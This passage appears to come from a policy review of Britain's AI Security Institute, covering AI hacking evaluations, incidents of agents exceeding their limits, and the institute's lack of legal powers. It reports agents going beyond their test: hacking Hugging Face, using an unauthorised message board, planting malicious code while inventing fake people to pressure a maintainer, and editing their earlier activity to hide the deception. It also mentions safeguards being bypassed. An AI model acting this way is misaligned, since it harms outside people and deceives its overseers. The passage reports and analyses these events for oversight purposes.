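The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. De Zoete, the head of AISI, announced the result on X on 1 December, writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The government had founded AISI to minimise surprise. His remark supports the 2023 claim that nobody can reliably predict what the next model will do. It also suggests that the state's testers are not much better at predicting it than anyone else.

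The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might notice an intruder within fifteen hours. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-run company.

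*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private evaluator that has also worked with AISI, provides a partial check and also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's tests on real software and hardware include challenges at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite".

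It is harder to say how long safeguards will limit the danger. AISI's testers needed about six hours to find a technique that got round GPT-5.5's protections against hacking requests. Models that anyone can download are a bigger problem, because their users can remove the safeguards altogether. AISI found in 2026 that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that they might not match the closed models' most recent jumps in ability as quickly. If they do, criminals could have a model close to GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, during 2027.

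The evidence since 2023 supports the government's worry about cyber attacks more than any of its other worries. It also supports Martin's advice, since the models get into systems through the kinds of weakness he thought governments had neglected, and AISI's main recommendation to businesses is still to get the basics of cyber security right.

### Loss of control

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around the limits of a test. According to Onwurah's letter, they communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. AISI also had an incident that month.

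The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with agents using seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs, though most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

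AISI's own choices contributed to this. It had turned off the models' cyber safeguards and given the agents open access to the internet, without telling them not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but some agents behaved the same way when their instructions were correct. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that they were deceiving real people.

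The July incidents bear out half of the 2023 worry about loss of control, because the agents acted against their operators' intentions. The agents at AISI used deception without being told to, because it helped them finish the task. AISI's staff could still stop them, and ended every run within an hour of the alarm. The agents did not try to break out of the secure environment or attack AISI's systems. But they had been active for up to three days before AISI noticed, and it noticed only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

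More capable models may not behave better. The AI Security Institute reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The two gravest possibilities raised in 2023 remain untested. One is a system that resists every attempt to stop it, and the other is a society that hands over so many decisions to AI that it cannot take them back. None of the incidents involved a system that resisted every attempt to stop it, though they make one easier to imagine.

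None of this evidence existed when Sunak made his decisions, so it cannot show that he had adequate grounds for them. In 2023 he had a plausible argument and much testimony from interested parties. That was enough to justify funding research, and the later results show that the research addressed a real problem.

### Testing without legal powers

AISI still cannot force a company to give it a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on companies' goodwill and that only legislation would change this. The arrangement has often worked. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and its testers told News Times that companies try to fix what AISI finds. It has also published results that embarrassed both the companies and itself, which suggests its judgement is reasonably independent.

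AISI's access is limited. The companies do not tell it how they train their leading models, and they decide whether to wait for its findings before releasing them. When AISI's testers got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI changed the safeguards and released the model, but AISI could not properly check that the final version worked. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that it did. Sunak had created the institute so that companies would not be left to judge the safety of their own models, but in this case OpenAI still made the final assessment itself.

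In September 2026 the White House interfered too, asking the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Also in September, Onwurah asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face.

A British law could require companies to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain, and could give AISI the right to check the final safeguards. Such a law would have dealt with the GPT-5.5 problem. It would do less about a request from the White House, because an American company could obey its own government and release the model in Britain later, or not at all.
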